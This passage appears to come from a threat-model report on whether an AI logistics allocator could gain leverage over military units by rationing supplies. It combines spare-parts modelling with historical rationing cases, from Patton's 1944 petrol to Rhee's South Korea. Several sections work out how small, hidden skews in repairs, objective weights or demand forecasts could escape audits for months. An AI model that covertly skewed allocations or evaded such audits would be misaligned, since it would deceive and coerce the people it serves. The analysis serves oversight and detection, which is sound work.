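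Diverting spares works faster than slowing repairs. The southern squadron gets back about one repaired part every two days. If an allocator sends the next four north instead, the split of spares goes from 10 each to 14 in the north and 6 in the south after about eight days. A commander can reverse this in about the same time by taking spares from the northern squadron.

Real repair times vary, which makes these dates less exact. If they vary widely (an exponential distribution) and their average doubles from 20 to 40 days for newly broken parts, the average pipeline grows from 10 to about 11.5 by day 20 and to only 14 by day 40. Some effects appear early, but most of the damage comes later. In either case, slower repairs would hardly affect a week-long battle but would matter in a long campaign.

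### What chance can hide

Random failures alone sometimes leave a squadron short of aircraft, so they could mask unfair treatment by an allocator. Under fair treatment, with ten spares and 20-day repairs, the southern squadron has four or more aircraft grounded on about 14 per cent of days, so a commander who finds four grounded one morning has no reason to suspect anything. With six spares, an average of four aircraft are grounded, and four or more are grounded on 54 per cent of days.

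When repairs also take 40 days, the shortage is typically 14 grounded aircraft. By chance, 14 or more would be grounded on only about 0.01 per cent of days. A shortage that large would probably make officers start asking questions at once, though they might blame the depot or the enemy before the software.

Real failures vary more than a Poisson distribution implies. Crawford (1988), in *Variability in the Demands for Aircraft Spare Parts*, compared Air Force data with the models' assumptions and found "pervasive and important" differences. Demand varied more than the models assumed, and the number of parts in repair varied even more. If the variance of the pipeline is twice its mean, instead of equal to it as in a Poisson distribution, a fairly treated squadron has four or more aircraft grounded on 20 per cent of days and 14 or more on about 0.7 per cent. Shortages of 14 or more are then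 over 50 times as common as under the Poisson assumption, so a large skew against a squadron is easier to mistake for bad luck.

An audit over many days reduces the role of luck, but slowly, because today's shortage and tomorrow's involve mostly the same parts. A month of daily readings is worth little more than one or two independent ones. If repairs take 20 days, an auditor needs to space the readings 20 days apart. In ten such readings, which take six months, the squadron with six spares would be short of four or more aircraft about five times. Under fair treatment, it would be that short in five or more of the ten readings in only about 0.6 per cent of cases. The auditor could then be fairly confident that the treatment was unfair, but only after six months, which is a long time in a war.

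The skew shows up in records of stocks and repairs much sooner than it does in shortages. An auditor who counts the southern squadron's spares, including those in repair, will immediately find six instead of ten. The auditor can also check repair times. Even if individual repairs vary widely around an average of 20 days, the average of 20 repairs should usually fall between 11 and 29 days, so an average of 40 would stand out. But if the suspected system keeps the records, the auditor has to check some of them against what is on the shelves and in the workshops.

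A slight skew is harder to catch. Adding five days to each repair, which raises the average from 20 days to 25, would lower availability in a squadron with ten spares from 95 to 88 per cent, a loss of nearly two aircraft. An auditor would need about 64 repairs to detect the change with reasonable confidence, and the squadron takes more than four months to break that many parts. This supports premise 3, that a system could skew supplies without anyone noticing in time, but only for small skews.

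Human discretion also causes shipments to depart from the rules. *A Comparison of Two Systems for Distributing Spare Parts* (Culosi and Eichorn, 1993) compared actual shipments with the Pentagon's priority codes, which rank requests by the importance of the unit and the urgency of its need. Over 90 days, only 79 per cent of 6,253 allocations matched what the codes alone would have produced. In many of the remaining cases, the officials who managed each part had overridden the codes. An auditor investigating every departure would have had about 1,300 cases to examine.

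The officials who broke the rules had mostly improved matters. Without their intervention, between 2.5 and 29 per cent more aircraft would have been grounded, depending on the period and on whether the calculation assumed peace or war. Breaking the rules was therefore no sign of bad faith, so an auditor would have to look for departures that repeatedly favoured the same units.

Culosi and Eichorn also offer a measure that would help. In their example, five equal bases each have a goal of no more than four grounded aircraft. One allocation leaves 12, 10, 8, 2 and 2 aircraft grounded, and another leaves 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. Both add up to 34, so the difference doesn't show in the total. Their measure squares each base's excess over its goal, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is 4.82 for the first allocation and 2.83 for the second. A headquarters that tracked this figure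 would notice shortages concentrating at a few bases, though it would still have to work out whether anyone intended this.

### What the example leaves out

The two-squadron example makes several assumptions, and they don't all push its results in the same direction.

The example has only one type of part, but a real aircraft can be grounded for lack of any of hundreds, so it understates how many would be idle. With ten part types like this one, each with ten spares, a squadron would have about ten aircraft idle instead of one. Mechanics can reduce this number by cannibalisation, taking good parts from one grounded aircraft to fix another. If they do this whenever possible, the ten shortages are confined to about five aircraft. Cannibalisation helps less when every type of part is short, as might happen if an allocator neglected the whole squadron.

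The example also keeps the failure rate constant. Failures may jump when a war begins, and the skew then does more harm, and does it sooner. But the figure of 42 per cent assumes that the remaining aircraft fly extra missions to make up for the grounded ones. If they fly only their normal share, fewer missions are flown and fewer parts fail as aircraft are grounded, and availability settles at about 68 per cent. The most severe result in the example therefore depends on the assumption of extra missions. Hillestad and Carrillo make the same point about their own models, which tend to predict worse performance than a squadron would achieve.

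The example assumes that neither squadron lends parts to the other. Sherbrooke left such lending out of METRIC because it was rare in practice. If the squadrons shared all 20 spares freely, they could keep about 96 per cent of their 48 aircraft flying, however the spares were officially divided. Lending offers less protection against slow repairs. If the southern squadron's parts took 40 days to repair, both squadrons would average about 79 per cent, and the northern squadron would also have reason to complain about the workshop. The example therefore exaggerates an allocator's power over units that can drive to their neighbours for parts, and is more accurate for isolated bases.

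Finally, the example assumes that the workshop has unlimited capacity. In reality, parts queue for mechanics and test equipment, so shortages are worse, and favouring one unit's parts delays another's. *Dyna-METRIC Version 4* (Isaacson, Boren and colleagues, 1988) describes a later RAND model that includes wartime surges and limits on repair. The example is better evidence for the direction of these effects, and for the role of scarcity, than for the exact percentages.

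### How the objective decides who goes short

An allocator can leave a unit short of parts without breaking any rules. It may only be maximising the objective it was given, and small changes to that objective can send the parts elsewhere.

Sherbrooke compared several objectives for METRIC. A common one is the fill rate, the share of requests that supply can meet at once. Suppose a planner can afford one spare and must choose between two parts that are alike except that the base can repair one quickly, while the other spends much longer at the depot. To maximise the fill rate, the planner would buy the part with the quick repair, since it will be back on the shelf sooner to meet another request. To minimise backorders, the planner would buy the other part, because its absence grounds an aircraft for longer. A squadron that depended heavily on the depot would therefore do badly if officers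 judged the supply system by its fill rate.

METRIC minimises backorders and lets the user weight each base by what Sherbrooke calls its essentiality. In the two-squadron example with 20 spares, equal weights give each squadron ten. The split becomes 11 to 9 if a backorder in the north counts double, 13 to 7 if it counts four times as much, and 14 to 6, the split in the example, if it counts about six and a half times as much. Anyone who could change this one weight could therefore produce the full skew, and the change would look like an ordinary military judgement about which squadron matters more. Sherbrooke thought the weights should probably not vary by base in most planning, partly because large differences conflict with METRIC's assumption that the depot serves requests in order.

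DRIVE had no such weights. Eichorn calls the availability target its only "control knob", and a command could have raised its targets to draw parts away from other commands. To prevent this, his proposed rules let each command adjust its own units' targets only if their average stayed the same. A similar limit on an AI system would confine any skew to one command, but it wouldn't protect a squadron within that command from neglect.

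Trying to meet every unit's target can also reduce the total number of available aircraft. In an illustration by Culosi and Eichorn, two units of equal size each have a target of 85 per cent availability and start at 84 and 94 per cent. DRIVE might move them to 86 and 90 per cent, so that both meet the target but their average falls from 89 to 88. This would please the commander of the weaker unit but not a commander who needed as many aircraft as possible.

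*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models where to put supplies and equipment before a war. It simulates five bases in the Pacific and Indian Oceans and 20 assets, including aircraft, fuel depots, munitions, repair crews and medical units. Each base can hold five assets and has a strategic value between 0.78 and 0.95. Every asset gradually loses readiness, and a simple rule determines when it is repaired or resupplied.

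In the baseline, a "greedy" rule fills the most valuable base first, then the next. Twenty assets exactly fill four bases, so the fifth, Diego Garcia, gets nothing in any run. The values assigned to the bases seem to be matters of opinion, and Diego Garcia's is 0.78, just below Camp Smith's 0.80. Raising Diego Garcia's value to 0.81 would give it five assets and leave Camp Smith with none.

Norris and colleagues found that scattering the assets at random scored 25 per cent higher than the greedy rule. The score multiplies readiness by the share of bases that have at least one asset. Readiness was the same under both rules, so the whole gap comes from coverage: random placement covered five bases and the greedy rule covered four.

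They also report that threat-adjusted readiness drops 57 per cent when the enemy concentrates on valuable bases. Much of this drop comes from the heavier threat everywhere in that scenario. By the same formula, assets at Diego Garcia would also lose nearly half their adjusted readiness.

The improved rule discounts each base's value by the expected threat. It beat the greedy rule by up to 20 per cent when the threat varied with a base's value, but did no better when the threat was the same everywhere. It still fills bases in rank order, so its initial placement leaves one of the five empty, though not necessarily the same one the greedy rule leaves empty.

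A third rule anticipates an enemy who watches the deployment and adapts. Norris and colleagues tested it on a case in which the most valuable base looked safe but faced a small chance of a devastating attack. Against an enemy who saw everything, the third rule scored 0.058 and the second scored 0.022. When the threat to the valuable bases was obvious from the start, the third rule scored lower than the second against the same enemy, 0.027 to 0.065. Its advantage depends on the planners having been deceived. Because the repair rule treats every base alike, the model can show which bases start with nothing but not what happens when an allocator favors some bases when assigning repairs.

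In combat models, too, the best allocation of troops depends on the goal. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) compares several goals for an army that is too small to wipe out the enemy everywhere. If the army wants to maximise enemy losses, it may still send some troops to a hard battlefield. If it wants to maximise the number of battlefields on which it eliminates the enemy completely, partial success on a battlefield counts for nothing, so the best plan is to take the easiest ones first and send nobody to the hardest.

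Even an objective that seems fair gives power to whoever supplies the figures. *A Dynamic Inventory Rationing Model for Last-Mile Delivery of Medication* (2026), a study of community health workers' supplies in Liberia, finds that if fairness is the only objective, every site should receive the same fraction of its expected demand when stock is short. A program that divided an army's diesel this way and also forecast the demand could put one brigade's needs a fifth too low. That brigade would then receive nearly a fifth less fuel than its fair share, and the allocation would still pass any check that used the same forecast.

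## Cases of rationing within one side

In principle, an allocator can ground half a squadron by slowing its repairs. It is less clear that anyone has used such power to make commanders do what they otherwise wouldn't, as the argument for lasting leverage requires (premise 5). The best cases to examine are armies that ran short of supplies and had to decide which of their own forces would go without.

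### Petrol for Patton, August and September 1944

In late August 1944, the Allied armies were chasing the Germans across northern France faster than their supplies could follow. There was plenty of petrol in Normandy but too few trucks to move it. According to *Towards the Heart of Germany* (Blumenson 1961), a chapter of the US Army's official history, at least 90 per cent of all supplies on the Continent lay near the invasion beaches, some 300 miles behind the armies' own dumps.

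Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, wanted the main attack to go north-east, towards Antwerp and the industrial Ruhr. He therefore gave most of the American petrol to Courtney Hodges's First Army, which was supporting the British there. Omar Bradley, who commanded both American armies in the pursuit, implemented this priority on 27 August. George Patton's Third Army, heading east towards Metz, was second in line for petrol.

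*The Halt at the Meuse* (Cole, 1950) reports that on 28 August, Third Army's fuel deliveries fell short of its daily consumption by 100,000 gallons, about what one armoured division burned in a day of cross-country fighting. On 30 August it received 31,975 gallons, 8 per cent of the roughly 400,000 it needed. By the morning of 2 September it was at a standstill.

The fuel shortage halted Patton's army before orders did. Bradley had told Patton on 28 August to go on to the river Meuse if he thought it "advisable and feasible", and Patton never considered stopping short of it. When one of his corps commanders, Manton Eddy, asked whether he could let his tanks run dry on the far side, Patton's chief of staff replied that Patton would not object. On 2 September, after meeting Eisenhower, Patton telephoned his headquarters to forbid any advance beyond the Meuse bridgeheads, except by cavalry patrols,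 but his leading units could already no longer move.

At the same meeting, Eisenhower agreed to resume sending petrol to Third Army, and on 5 September Bradley began dividing the first 7,000 tons of daily supplies equally between the two armies. The severe cut had lasted about a week. A few days later, supply gave Bradley more precise influence. Ruppenthal recounts in *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy* that Patton learned he had to get most of his forces across the Moselle within the next few days or stop attacking. Neither army was receiving more than about half of what it needed, so the offensive made sense only if it succeeded quickly.

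Rationing continued in a milder form until 9 December. At the end of September, First Army was entitled to 5,400 tons a day for ten divisions (540 tons each) and Third Army to 3,100 tons for eight (just under 390 tons each). According to *Supplying the Armies*, another chapter of the official history, First Army had built up about seven days of petrol by mid-October, while Third Army averaged less than two days until the end of the month. Patton had to ration his own divisions. Transport then improved, and the allocator lost its power as the shortage ended. By the time rationing ended, First Army had asked for petrol shipments to stop and Third Army had sent back a million gallons.

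### How the armies got round the ration

Commanders eased the effects of rationing in several ways, the simplest of which was to capture fuel. Patton's troops took 37 railway wagons of German petrol and oil at Sens and more than 100,000 gallons in and around Châlons. Without this fuel, they probably wouldn't have reached the Meuse when they did. Some combat units were tempted to hijack trucks on the Red Ball Express, the one-way road system that carried supplies forward from Normandy, or to divert their loads.

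Armies also padded their requests. *Forward Movements*, also from the official history, gives the fullest account. In the autumn the armies said they needed 25,000 to 28,000 tons a day, yet they put supplies aside while receiving about 11,000. First Army had a reputation for "asking for the moon", and the armies' lists of critically short items included barber kits and handkerchiefs. Third Army sometimes asked for too little. An allocator who trusted the requests would have rewarded the army that exaggerated most. Eisenhower's headquarters took to cutting the requests. For early November, Bradley's staff asked for 33,430 tons a day, the planners recommended 27,000, and headquarters finally promised 20,000, of which only 12,400 arrived.

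Bradley himself tried to have scarce transport aircraft carry supplies, but Eisenhower had reserved them for a parachute landing at Tournai in Belgium. Bradley warned that his ground troops would get there first, then ordered Hodges to make sure of it, although Tournai lay in the British zone. The troops arrived two hours before his deadline and stopped, largely because they had run out of petrol. Eisenhower cancelled the landing.

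The Communications Zone moved the supplies and ran the ports, depots and long-distance transport. It didn't set the priorities, but it had discretion over what went into the trucks. If the requested items weren't within reach, it often filled the space with something else, and it cancelled requests it couldn't meet within two days. The armies suspected it of trying to set tonnage records.

The Communications Zone's figures were also in doubt. It reported delivering 127,000 tons to the armies between 16 and 24 September, about twice what it had promised. Bradley's supply chief, General Moses, replied that the armies had recorded only 84,000 tons, of which they had fetched 23,000 in their own trucks. By his account, 40,000 tons of the deliveries came from dumps that the armies had left behind during their advance, and the Communications Zone had already taken credit for bringing those supplies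 forward.

Moses could expose this because the armies kept their own receipts instead of relying on a shared record. The Communications Zone is also the nearest counterpart in this case to a logistics program, because it carried out other people's priorities with wide discretion over the details. It greatly frustrated the armies but gained no visible influence over them. In October, Eisenhower's staff prepared to take over setting priorities, and they later overruled the Communications Zone's delivery estimates, raising some and lowering others.

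### Whether the petrol would have changed the war

Eddy wrote in his diary that with enough fuel "this war might be over in a matter of a few weeks". If he was right, whoever allocated the fuel made one of the most consequential decisions of the war in Europe.

Blumenson's *The Drive Beyond the Seine* argues that Third Army's brief halt did not create the organised resistance it met when it attacked towards the Moselle in September. By 29 August the German high command had already assigned several new divisions and two tank brigades to the gap in front of Patton. Had Patton broken through, he would have met the same resistance at the Rhine. This is a strong argument that pressing on would not have ended the war quickly, but a weaker one that the Moselle would have been just as well defended, because a division assigned on 29 August may have taken a week or more to arrive. Cole notes that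 at the beginning of September the Germans facing Third Army were too weak even to counterattack its stranded units. The halt may well have lost the Allies an easy river crossing, though not a quick victory.

Veterans and historians have also disagreed about whom to blame. *The Tyranny of Logistics* lists accusations of high-level politics, favouritism towards the British and black-marketeering by supply troops, along with the British complaint that Patton's own advance strained transport. Ruppenthal thinks that those who believed in a single decisive thrust, whether Patton's or the British one, overestimated how much the supply system could carry. All of these works come from US Army historians, who had access to the records but also an interest in defending the high command's decisions.

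The dispute matters less than it seems for the question of leverage, because Eisenhower could already give Patton orders and could have dismissed him. Controlling the petrol made it hard for Patton to stretch those orders, which was useful with a general of his kind, but Eisenhower had other ways to get Patton's obedience.

### Wagner's shells, spring 2023

The Wagner Group is a harder test because its leader, the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, did not fully accept the authority of the Russian defence ministry. Wagner was a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine and relied on the ministry for its shells. In the spring of 2023, it was close to taking the city of Bakhmut after months of fighting with heavy casualties.

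On 28 April, Prigozhin wrote to the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, threatening to withdraw from Bakhmut unless the ministry sent more ammunition. He said he was getting 20 to 25 per cent of the basic artillery supplies he needed (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023). The next day he said he was getting 800 shells a day out of 4,000, and that he really needed 80,000, which he described as his earlier allowance. By 5 May he claimed that only 10 per cent had arrived since the start of the month, and elsewhere that he was 70 per cent short.

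All these figures come from Prigozhin, and they don't agree. The 80,000 figure is hard to believe, since most outside estimates of what the whole Russian army was firing each day that spring were far lower. He was bargaining, so he had reason to exaggerate. The cut itself was probably real. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 29, 2023*, from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, linked it to apparent efforts by the ministry to reduce Wagner's influence. But Russia was also short of shells generally, and the ministry could have favoured its own troops without any plan to control Prigozhin.

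If Prigozhin's lowest figure was accurate, Wagner was about as badly supplied as Third Army had been on 30 August 1944. Patton had taken his problem to Bradley's headquarters, but Prigozhin took his to the public. In a video posted on 4 May, he stood at night in front of rows of dead fighters, about 30 according to The Moscow Times (2023), and shouted at Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, demanding to know where the ammunition was. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2023) records that the next day, surrounded by his men, he announced that Wagner would leave Bakhmut on 10 May and hand its positions to the defence ministry. In the statement published by the Kyiv Post, he said he was appealing openly because nobody had acted on his letters. The Kremlin declined to comment.

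On 7 May, Prigozhin said he had been promised as much ammunition as he needed, Russian Life (2023) reported, citing Al Jazeera. Two days later he threatened to leave again, so either the shells had not come or he wanted more. *Wagner Group leader gives Russian Defence Minister an ultimatum* (Mazurenko, 2023) reports that he also said he had received a combat order that treated withdrawal as treason. Wagner stayed past 10 May. On 20 May he claimed to have captured all of Bakhmut and said his men would leave by 25 May to rest and retrain, while still accusing Shoigu and Gerasimov of having held him back (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Dispute between presidents*, 2023).

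For several weeks the cut in shells produced neither obedience nor revolt. Wagner kept fighting where the ministry wanted it to fight, but Prigozhin wanted Bakhmut for his own reasons, and he never became more deferential. He also had leverage, because if Wagner had walked out, the army would have had to find troops for its part of the front at a few days' notice. An allocator has the least leverage over a unit that it can't spare. When the ministry needed to stop Prigozhin leaving, it seems to have relied on the law of treason rather than on its control of the shells.

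### From the shells to the mutiny

The revolt came in June, after the battle for Bakhmut had ended and Wagner had largely left the front. On 10 June, Shoigu ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with the defence ministry by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin refused, and President Vladimir Putin publicly backed the contracts. On 23 June, Prigozhin accused the ministry of attacking his camps. His men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within a few hundred kilometres of Moscow. Prigozhin called off the revolt on 24 June under a deal brokered by Belarus, and died in a plane crash two months later.

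The contract order was the more immediate cause of the mutiny, and the shell dispute at most contributed to it. The dispute had made Prigozhin's quarrel with Shoigu and Gerasimov public and bitter, and it may have taught him that threats worked. But he was getting some ammunition throughout, and a revolt of this kind didn't need much artillery. In July the ministry reported that it had collected more than 2,500 tonnes of ammunition from Wagner, which suggests that the group was still armed after months of complaining about shortages.

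The ministry eventually won through the contract order, the president's support and the failure of the mutiny, and Wagner lost its leader and most of its independence. If the ministry rationed shells to make Prigozhin obey, the rationing failed, and it gave him a grievance that his men and much of the Russian pro-war public easily understood.

### Rulers who keep their own armies short

Some rulers ration supplies because they fear their own officers. For example, soldiers keep their rifles while a more trusted force guards the ammunition depot, or a tank regiment near the capital gets only enough fuel for training. Political scientists call such precautions coup-proofing, a term that also covers promoting relatives, spying on officers and building a second army to balance the first. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) described the pattern in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria.

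A ruler who coup-proofs his army by controlling its supplies usually wants only to keep it from acting against him, so withholding supplies is enough. This makes coup-proofing the longest-lasting case of control over supplies within one side, and some rulers kept it up for decades. But it depends on loyal armed guards at the depot. If an official had only the power to approve shipments, a regiment that knew where the ammunition was would soon take it.

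Rationing can fail to stop a small conspiracy, which needs few bullets and little petrol. Egyptian soldiers were not supposed to carry live ammunition at the military parade in Cairo on 6 October 1981, but a lieutenant smuggled some in, and he and a few others used it to kill President Anwar Sadat.

Keeping an army short of supplies to prevent a coup can also provoke one. Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah built up a well-equipped guard regiment in the 1960s while regular soldiers went short of boots and uniforms. The army overthrew him in February 1966, and two of the leading officers, Afrifa and Ocran, later cited neglect of the army as one of their reasons. They had other reasons, including Nkrumah's interference in promotions and the state of the economy. Their accounts may also be self-serving, since coup leaders tend to give respectable motives afterwards.

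Comparative research has similar findings. De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) finds that rival armed forces make coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new one can provoke an attempt, because officers see it as a threat to their position. The harm to battlefield performance is better established. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) studied wars between states from 1967 to 1999 and found that countries that did more to coup-proof their forces fought less effectively. Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) attributes this to restrictions on training, promotion, command and information sharing. In one of its cases, Iraqi forces fought much better late in the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein relaxed these restrictions for some units.

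None of these studies isolates control of ammunition or fuel. De Bruin, like Pilster and Böhmelt, mostly counts rival forces, and Talmadge looks at how armies are run. The claim that rationing supplies has similar effects is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, since a unit that never fires live rounds won't shoot well.

A ruler may accept a weaker army to keep himself safe, but an AI system that weakened an army as much would risk an inquiry.

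### Interceptors in 2025 and 2026

Interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, are among the scarcest American military supplies today. Patriot interceptors are in demand in Ukraine, the Middle East, Europe and the Pacific, and they have few substitutes against ballistic missiles. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the newest type in 2025 to the United States and all other customers combined. In January 2026 it agreed with the Pentagon to increase output over seven years to 2,000 a year, but until then someone has to decide who gets the available interceptors first.

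When American regional commanders want the same missiles, the Secretary of Defense decides who gets them. The US government also sets the order in which foreign buyers receive theirs, because it handles the sales. The Pentagon has published no formula for weighing a battery in Poland against one in Qatar, and the decisions of 2025 do not appear to have followed one.

At the start of July 2025, the Pentagon held up a shipment of weapons to Ukraine that included Patriot interceptors. Its spokesman described the pause as part of a capability review to ensure that aid matched American priorities. About a week later, President Donald Trump said that Ukraine would get more defensive weapons, and deliveries resumed. When a reporter asked him who had ordered the pause, he said he didn't know. Even in a government with a clear chain of command and easy communication, a major allocation decision could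 take effect without the president being able to say who had made it, although this one lasted only days once it had become public and he objected.

The United States then put Ukraine ahead of other customers. In mid-July, Switzerland announced that the Patriot systems it had ordered in 2022 would arrive late because the United States wanted to support Ukraine first. Germany agreed to give Ukraine more of its own Patriot systems, and in return the United States promised it early delivery of new ones.

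The German deal is the clearest case here of an allocator using a place in the queue to get something. But it was an open bargain between governments, and both sides wanted Ukraine to have the systems. Customers who can wait or buy elsewhere can limit a supplier state's power over them, though slowly. In September 2025, Denmark chose the French-Italian SAMP/T over Patriot for its long-range air defence, and delivery times were among the factors it considered.

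### What commanders and ministers can't tell us about software

These allocators' influence came only partly from controlling supplies. Eisenhower also had his rank, Shoigu had the president's backing, and coup-proofing rulers had armed guards. We can't tell from history how much influence the supplies alone gave them. An AI system that controlled the same petrol but had no rank would probably have had less hold over Patton than Eisenhower did.

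The commanders who went short knew who was responsible and roughly why. Patton could argue with Bradley, who could argue with Eisenhower. Prigozhin blamed Shoigu and Gerasimov by name on video. A commander who suspects that a scheduling program is holding back his brigade's supplies can complain to the officer in charge of the program, but that officer may not know why it ranked the brigade last.

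The record is also biased. Historians know about these cases because somebody noticed the shortage, objected and left documents or videos behind. A supply officer who quietly favoured his old regiment for a year would not appear in the record. The cases are therefore much better evidence about open denial of supplies than about hidden denial.

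## Cases of supplier states and the forces they equip

A state that equips another country's forces usually can't give their generals orders or dismiss them. Its influence over those generals therefore depends more on supplies than Eisenhower's influence over Patton did, although treaties, trade and money also play a part.

### South Korea under Rhee, 1953 and 1954

In the spring of 1953, the United States was negotiating an armistice that would leave Korea divided. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to fight on until he had unified the country. He threatened to withdraw his army from the UN Command, the American-led headquarters that directed it. According to *The United States*, Hwang's doctoral thesis on relations between the two countries, South Korean troops held about two-thirds of the front.

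Mark Clark, the American general who led the UN Command, told Washington in April 1953 that after an armistice he could arrange supplies to control what the South Korean army could do, but that the army would be weaker if the Communists attacked while he was making the change. In May, Maxwell Taylor, the commander of the US Eighth Army, drew up a contingency plan in case South Korean units stopped responding to orders. Under Taylor's *Outline Plan Everready* (1953), the Americans would start by lowering stocks near the front. They could then make further supplies conditional on obedience, cut off fuel and munitions, and even proclaim a military government. At the end of May, the Joint Chiefs of Staff withheld permission to carry out the plan, though they didn't rule out extreme measures in an emergency.

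The United States severely restricted South Korea's military supplies. Staats (1954), in *Progress Report on NSC 170/1 Korea*, forwarded a White House board's finding that it was "no longer practical" to restrict the country's ammunition and other material "so drastically as in the past". The best indication of what the army could do under these limits is an October 1953 intelligence estimate, *Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action of the Republic of Korea*, later published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series. The army had about 580,000 men and depended almost completely on the UN Command for logistics. US intelligence agencies thought it could sustain an all-out attack for about three days, or somewhat longer if it seized UN supply dumps. Their estimate was never tested because Rhee never ordered the attack.

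The evidence that the United States cut the army's fuel is weaker. Taylor's plan allowed for a cut, and in November 1954 Clark's successor, John Hull (1954), proposed giving South Korea only enough fuel for essential transport and lubrication, with none for civilian heating. But both were proposals for what to do if Rhee refused to cooperate.

The limits on ammunition physically restrained South Korean forces. Clark expected any South Korean ground attack to be limited and fairly short because he controlled their supplies. But he also listed many things Rhee could do without ammunition, such as freeing prisoners of war or calling strikes among the Korean labourers who kept the UN ports and supply lines running. In June, Clark warned Rhee that such defiance would destroy South Korea if the country lost American logistical support. On 18 June, Korean guards acting on Rhee's orders released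 tens of thousands of North Korean prisoners, and the armistice talks stopped.

In July, Rhee agreed not to obstruct the armistice. By then the Americans had promised him a mutual defence treaty, economic aid and an army of about 20 divisions. In return he dropped several demands, including one that Chinese troops leave Korea first. The promise of future supplies may have mattered as much as any threat to cut them. When Taylor pointed out in June that a political conference would leave time to complete the 20 divisions, Rhee seemed to find an armistice less repugnant.

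The Americans still feared that South Korean President Syngman Rhee would attack the North alone. In autumn 1953, a policy paper, *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), included a draft warning to Rhee that if he attacked, he would get no military or logistical support and all economic aid would stop at once. Officials also wanted his formal written assurance that he would never attack alone. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 172d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Vice President Richard Nixon raised the matter with Rhee during a visit to Korea. Rhee replied in a letter to President Eisenhower, promising only to consult him before attacking.

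The economic part of the American threat had little force. At the council's 168th meeting, in October 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called American economic leverage over Rhee "at the moment worthless". A dispute over exchange rates had held up the aid, so South Koreans had received little of it and would lose little if it were cut off.

Three days of fighting might also have been enough for Rhee's purposes. US intelligence thought he might attack even if he saw only a slight chance of drawing the Americans in. National Security Council planners warned in an earlier version of the same policy paper that a South Korean army facing defeat for lack of supplies might try to seize American-held stocks.

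Rhee's generals were probably the more reliable restraint. Hull (1954), in *Matters of Concern to the Far East Command with Respect to Korea*, reported that they had once talked him out of an all-out offensive by convincing him it would fail. Hull didn't say whether the shortage of ammunition was their reason, though it would have been a good reason. When Hull learned in 1954 that the army's staff was again planning for unilateral action on Rhee's orders, he and Taylor made sure the senior generals knew they would get no American support.

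In October 1954, South Korea withheld a resource of its own, the local currency (hwan) it had been advancing to US forces, in a dispute over the exchange rate for repayment. The Americans began selling fuel for hwan and paying their Korean employees in US currency. Rhee then resumed the advances, which Ambassador Briggs (1954) took as proof that Rhee responded to firm action. In this dispute, fuel helped mainly because it gave the Americans another way to get hwan.

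On 17 November, the two governments initialled a broader agreement. The United States would provide up to $700 million in economic and military aid that fiscal year and support South Korean forces of 720,000, and South Korea would leave those forces under the UN Command's operational control. By then, American divisions were going home and the South Koreans were taking over more of their own logistics. The board whose report Staats forwarded thought these changes made a South Korean attack easier, but that the agreement and the aid made it less likely. According to a later intelligence estimate, quoted in an editorial note in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, South Korea's forces still depended almost entirely on American support, and field commanders were expected to stall if Rhee ordered them north.

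The Americans got their most important demand, since Rhee never attacked, but he didn't sign the armistice or promise unconditionally to respect it. We can't tell how much of the success came from the ammunition limits, because the treaty and the aid also gave him reasons not to attack.

### The embargo on Turkey, 1975 to 1978

Turkey invaded Cyprus in the summer of 1974, partly with American weapons. On 5 February 1975, Congress cut off arms sales and military aid to Turkey, including spare parts, until the president could certify substantial progress towards an agreement on military forces in Cyprus. President Gerald Ford opposed the embargo, so the Turks knew from the start that the American government was divided.

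The embargo weakened Turkey's forces, which relied heavily on American equipment. Officials in both countries described aircraft that couldn't fly for lack of parts. There is no agreed figure for how far readiness fell, but the decline was gradual. Turkey had stocks to draw on and bought fighters from Italy, and in October 1975 Congress allowed some deliveries to resume.

Turkey could also withhold something the United States needed. In July 1975, after the House of Representatives refused to relax the embargo, Turkey took control of the US installations on its territory and halted most of their work. Some of these installations monitored Soviet missile tests and were hard to replace. The United States was now losing intelligence, and Turkish troops remained in Cyprus.

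Congress voted to end the embargo in 1978, at President Jimmy Carter's urging, although Turkey hadn't withdrawn its troops from northern Cyprus, where they remain today. The embargo also strengthened Turkish support for a domestic arms industry. Aselsan, now one of Turkey's largest defence firms, was founded in 1975. Turkey had begun setting up such companies before the embargo, so the embargo wasn't the only cause of the industry's growth.

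### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Before the 1979 revolution, Iran bought 80 F-14 fighters from the United States and received 79. They were among the most complicated aircraft in service, and American contractors did much of the maintenance. The contractors left during the revolution. After Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the United States stopped supplying parts.

Iran still had F-14s in service more than 40 years after the cut-off, though many Western analysts had expected the fleet to be useless within a short time. It stripped some aircraft to repair others, made simpler parts itself and bought other parts through smugglers. Readiness clearly fell a long way, but estimates differ on how far. In the mid-1980s, during the war with Iraq, common estimates were that about a dozen could fly. Cooper and Bishop, who interviewed Iranian crews for a later history of the fleet,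 give considerably higher figures. Crews have reasons to exaggerate, but wartime intelligence also had trouble telling broken aircraft from those Iran was holding in reserve.

Histories of the war also mention an American-designed computer system for tracking parts, which the Iranians struggled to use after the contractors left. Mechanics sometimes lacked parts that were in Iranian warehouses all along. Losing the records could have much the same effect as losing the stock, at least until someone searched the shelves.

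The United States mainly wanted its diplomats back. In October 1980, Carter publicly offered to deliver the military goods Iran had already paid for if it released them. Iran was by then at war and badly needed parts, but it held the hostages until January 1981, and the deal that freed them was mostly about frozen Iranian money. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sold Iran anti-tank missiles and parts for air-defence missiles, hoping to free other Americans held by militants in Lebanon. The militants released three hostages and seized more. Iran's need for supplies gained the United States very little, and each sale gave the hostage-takers a reason to keep the remaining hostages.

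### The Afghan air force in 2021

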